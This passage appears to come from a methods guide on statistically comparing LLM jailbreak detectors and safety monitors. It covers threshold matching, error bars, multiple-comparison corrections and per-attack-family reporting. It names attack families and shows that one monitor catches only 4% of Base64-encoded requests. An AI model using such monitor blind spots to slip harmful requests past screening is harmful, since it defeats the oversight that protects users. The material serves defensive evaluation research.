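| Safe-Decoding | 8.0% ± 2.7 | 2.71 | 95.5% ± 0.8 | 0.85 |

Hu and colleagues note that Safe-Decoding has the highest TPR but also a much higher FPR. A rough calculation suggests that the threshold could explain its entire lead over Gradient Cuff. If Gradient Cuff's scores for harmful and benign prompts followed normal distributions with equal variance, its TPR of 88.3% at 2.2% FPR would rise to about 93% at 4% FPR and 96% at 8%. On the same assumption, its lead over LLaMA-Guard would grow from 12 points to about 17 at an equal FPR. Gradient Cuff's real ROC curve may have a different shape, so settling either comparison would require its actual scores.

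The FPRs are also uncertain because the test used only 100 benign prompts. Wilson intervals run from 0.6% to 7.3% for Gradient Cuff, 1.6% to 9.8% for LLaMA-Guard and 4.1% to 15.0% for Safe-Decoding, so any of the three could have a true FPR of 5%.

Hu and colleagues ran each experiment with five seeds and describe the ± values in their appendix as standard errors. All six values match the binomial calculation after rounding, so they almost certainly measure the error from sampling prompts, not the variation between seeds. The standard errors for the attacks probably understate even the sampling error, because the 600 attacks are 100 requests, each disguised in six ways. If all six versions of a request succeeded or failed together, Gradient Cuff's standard error would be 3.2 points instead of 1.3.

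A 95% interval would be about twice as wide as these ± values. The error bars in the paper's main chart instead show the standard deviation of the TPR across the six types of attack.

### Comparing with a yes-or-no classifier

To compare an adjustable classifier with a yes-or-no classifier, a researcher sets the adjustable one's threshold so that both have the same FPR. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier flags 10% of benign inputs and catches 85% of attacks. At 10% FPR, the invented detector has a threshold of 1.28 and catches 89%, which is 4 points better. Its 80% catch rate at 5% FPR looks worse only because the FPRs differ.

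The researcher counts how many benign calibration inputs the yes-or-no classifier flags, then sets the other classifier's threshold to flag the same number. A paired bootstrap should repeat both steps in every redraw, because the yes-or-no classifier's FPR is also an estimate. If that classifier flags 20 of 200 benign inputs, its true FPR could be from about 7% to 15%. The results table in this example should use the heading "TPR at 10% FPR".

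Hu and colleagues used this approach for Self-Reminder, a defense that adds safety instructions to the prompt and has no threshold. They set Gradient Cuff's target FPR to Self-Reminder's refusal rate on benign prompts. However, on the Llama-2 test prompts, Gradient Cuff's realized FPR was 7.0% and Self-Reminder's was 13.4%. Gradient Cuff also caught more attacks (96.8% against 82.0%), so the mismatch doesn't weaken the conclusion in this case.

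The choice of benign inputs for matching the rates can also affect which classifier comes out ahead. In the Gemini experiments by Kramár and colleagues, the probe they selected and a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash both missed 8.6% of short attacks. The probe had a lower FPR than Flash on harmless security questions (6.7% against 14.1%) but a higher one on ordinary prompts (0.7% against 0.3%). Lowering the probe's threshold to match Flash's FPR on security questions would probably put the probe ahead on detection, while raising it to match Flash's FPR on ordinary prompts would probably put Flash ahead. A researcher should choose the benign set before looking at the detection rates.

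A company that sells a detector can match its rivals' published FPRs without access to their systems. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own product, adjusts the product's threshold on each dataset to match the FPR that a competitor reported there. If the competitor reported none, it uses an FPR of 1% and marks the row. The paper acknowledges that choosing a threshold on the test data slightly overstates the product's score. A paired comparison also isn't possible, because published averages don't show which inputs a competitor missed.

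### Many comparisons at once

Comparing two classifiers across twelve attack families and four chat models gives 48 differences to test. If the classifiers were equally good and the tests were independent, about two differences would still be significant at the 5% level, and the chance of at least one would be 91%.

The Holm correction limits the chance of any false finding to 5%. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. For twelve families, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.42%. A's lead over B, with a p-value of 1.3%, would be significant as a single planned comparison but not as the smallest of twelve.

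Simultaneous intervals apply the same idea to the size of each gap:

1. In each bootstrap redraw, use the same redrawn inputs for every comparison.
2. For each comparison, divide the change from the original gap by that gap's standard error.
3. Record the largest absolute value over all the comparisons.
4. After all the redraws, let c be the 95th percentile of those largest values.
5. Report each gap ± c standard errors.

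With 72 independent comparisons, c would be about 3.4 instead of 1.96. This value is smaller when the comparisons are correlated, as they usually are when they share test inputs.

Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, used both methods to compare how well an activation probe and three simpler measures of a model's uncertainty detect an AI agent's wrong tool calls. They made 72 comparisons, covering three models, four test conditions, the three simpler measures and two ranking metrics. Their significance test randomly swapped the probe's scores with the simpler measure's, keeping all the scores from a task together. After Holm correction, six differences remained significant, all favoring the simpler measures and all from the same model and condition. But 22 of the 72 simultaneous intervals excluded zero.

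Bhandari and Lingthep report both counts and attribute the difference to how the two methods estimate uncertainty. Choosing between 6 and 22 after seeing the results would be another form of selection, so a researcher should name the main method in advance. All six corrected p-values are 0.0036, the lowest value possible with 10,000 random swaps and a separate correction for each metric's 36 tests (36/10,001 ≈ 0.0036).

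Running several seeds shouldn't increase the number of comparisons. If a researcher tests A against B separately for each of five seeds, one of the five tests may favor A by chance. Averaging the gap between A and B over the seeds within each bootstrap redraw gives a single interval for the average gap.

### Averages that hide a missed family

A single planned comparison of average detection rates avoids the multiple-comparison problem, but an average can hide an almost complete failure on one type of attack. MTK's TPR on Llama-3, for example, averages 74% but is only 0.2% on adversarial suffixes. In every run across the seeds that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had a TPR below 20%.

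One family can also decide which classifier appears better. Gradient Cuff's 12-point lead over LLaMA-Guard on Llama-2 comes from requests encoded in Base64, a way of writing text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols:

| Attack type | Gradient Cuff | LLaMA-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffixes (GCG) | 98.8% | 86.0% |
| Evolved templates (AutoDAN) | 84.2% | 96.0% |
| Rewriting by a language model (PAIR) | 77.0% | 78.0% |
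| Rewriting with a search tree (TAP) | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| Base64 | 80.2% | 4.0% |
| Translation | 94.6% | 98.0% |
| Average of all six | 88.3% | 76.0% |
| Average without Base64 | 89.9% | 90.4% |

The averages don't show that choosing LLaMA-Guard would leave a simple attack open unless the operator decodes Base64 before screening. An operator who does decode it might have no reason to prefer Gradient Cuff.

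The measured gain also depends on how a researcher weights the average. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, adding the first monitor to MTK intercepted 163 more of 1,729 successful attacks, a gain of 9.4 percentage points. When they gave each experimental configuration equal weight, the gain was 7.4 points. A large group of similar prompts can dominate the pooled figure, but an equal-weight average gives a group of 19 prompts as much influence as one of 500.

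### A reporting template

Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the source of the calibration data, the realized FPR on traffic like that of the deployed system, and the TPR for each attack family at a stated FPR. Readers also need to know what the error bars cover. For example, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) states in a table caption and the text introducing the table that the values are means over three seeds, with 95% bootstrap intervals resampled by request.

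Unreliable intervals are better left out of the report. Shire and Kim omit the bootstrap interval for the AUROC because the interval is unreliable when the AUROC is close to 1, and report the variation between seeds instead.

The example below uses invented data for two detectors, A and B, with 5,000 calibration prompts. It assumes that B also flags half of A's false positives.

| Item | Example |
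|---|---|
| Positive label | Attack prompts, whether or not they succeeded |
| Calibration set | 5,000 benign prompts from one month of a chatbot's traffic, one per user; the same set for A and B |
| Threshold rule | Conformal rank (the 4,751st of 5,000 sorted scores), set separately for A and B; ties pass |
| Target FPR | 5% of prompts |
| Realized FPR | A 4.8%, B 5.2%, on 2,000 other prompts from the same traffic |
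| Test attacks | 500, each built on a different request |
| TPR by family | Role-play (250 prompts): A 92%, B 86%. Translation (150): A 88%, B 82%. Suffixes (100): A 38%, B 42% |
| Average TPR | Pooled over prompts: A 80%, B 76%. Equal weight per family: A 73%, B 70% |
| Main comparison | Pooled TPR, planned in advance: A leads by 4.0 points, 95% interval 0.5 to 7.5 |
| Other comparisons | The family rates are descriptive, with no claim about which detector is better on any one family |
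| Contents of each redraw | Calibration prompts and attacks, the same ones for A and B, with both thresholds reset |
| Number of redraws | 10,000 |
| Number of seeds | Five training runs per detector |
| Selection rule | The run with the lowest loss on separate validation data, chosen before calibration |
| Meaning of the interval | Error from sampling calibration prompts and attacks, for the two chosen runs; excludes variation from retraining |

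If the researcher also publishes every input's score, label and request, others can repeat the comparison at a 1% FPR or add a third classifier.
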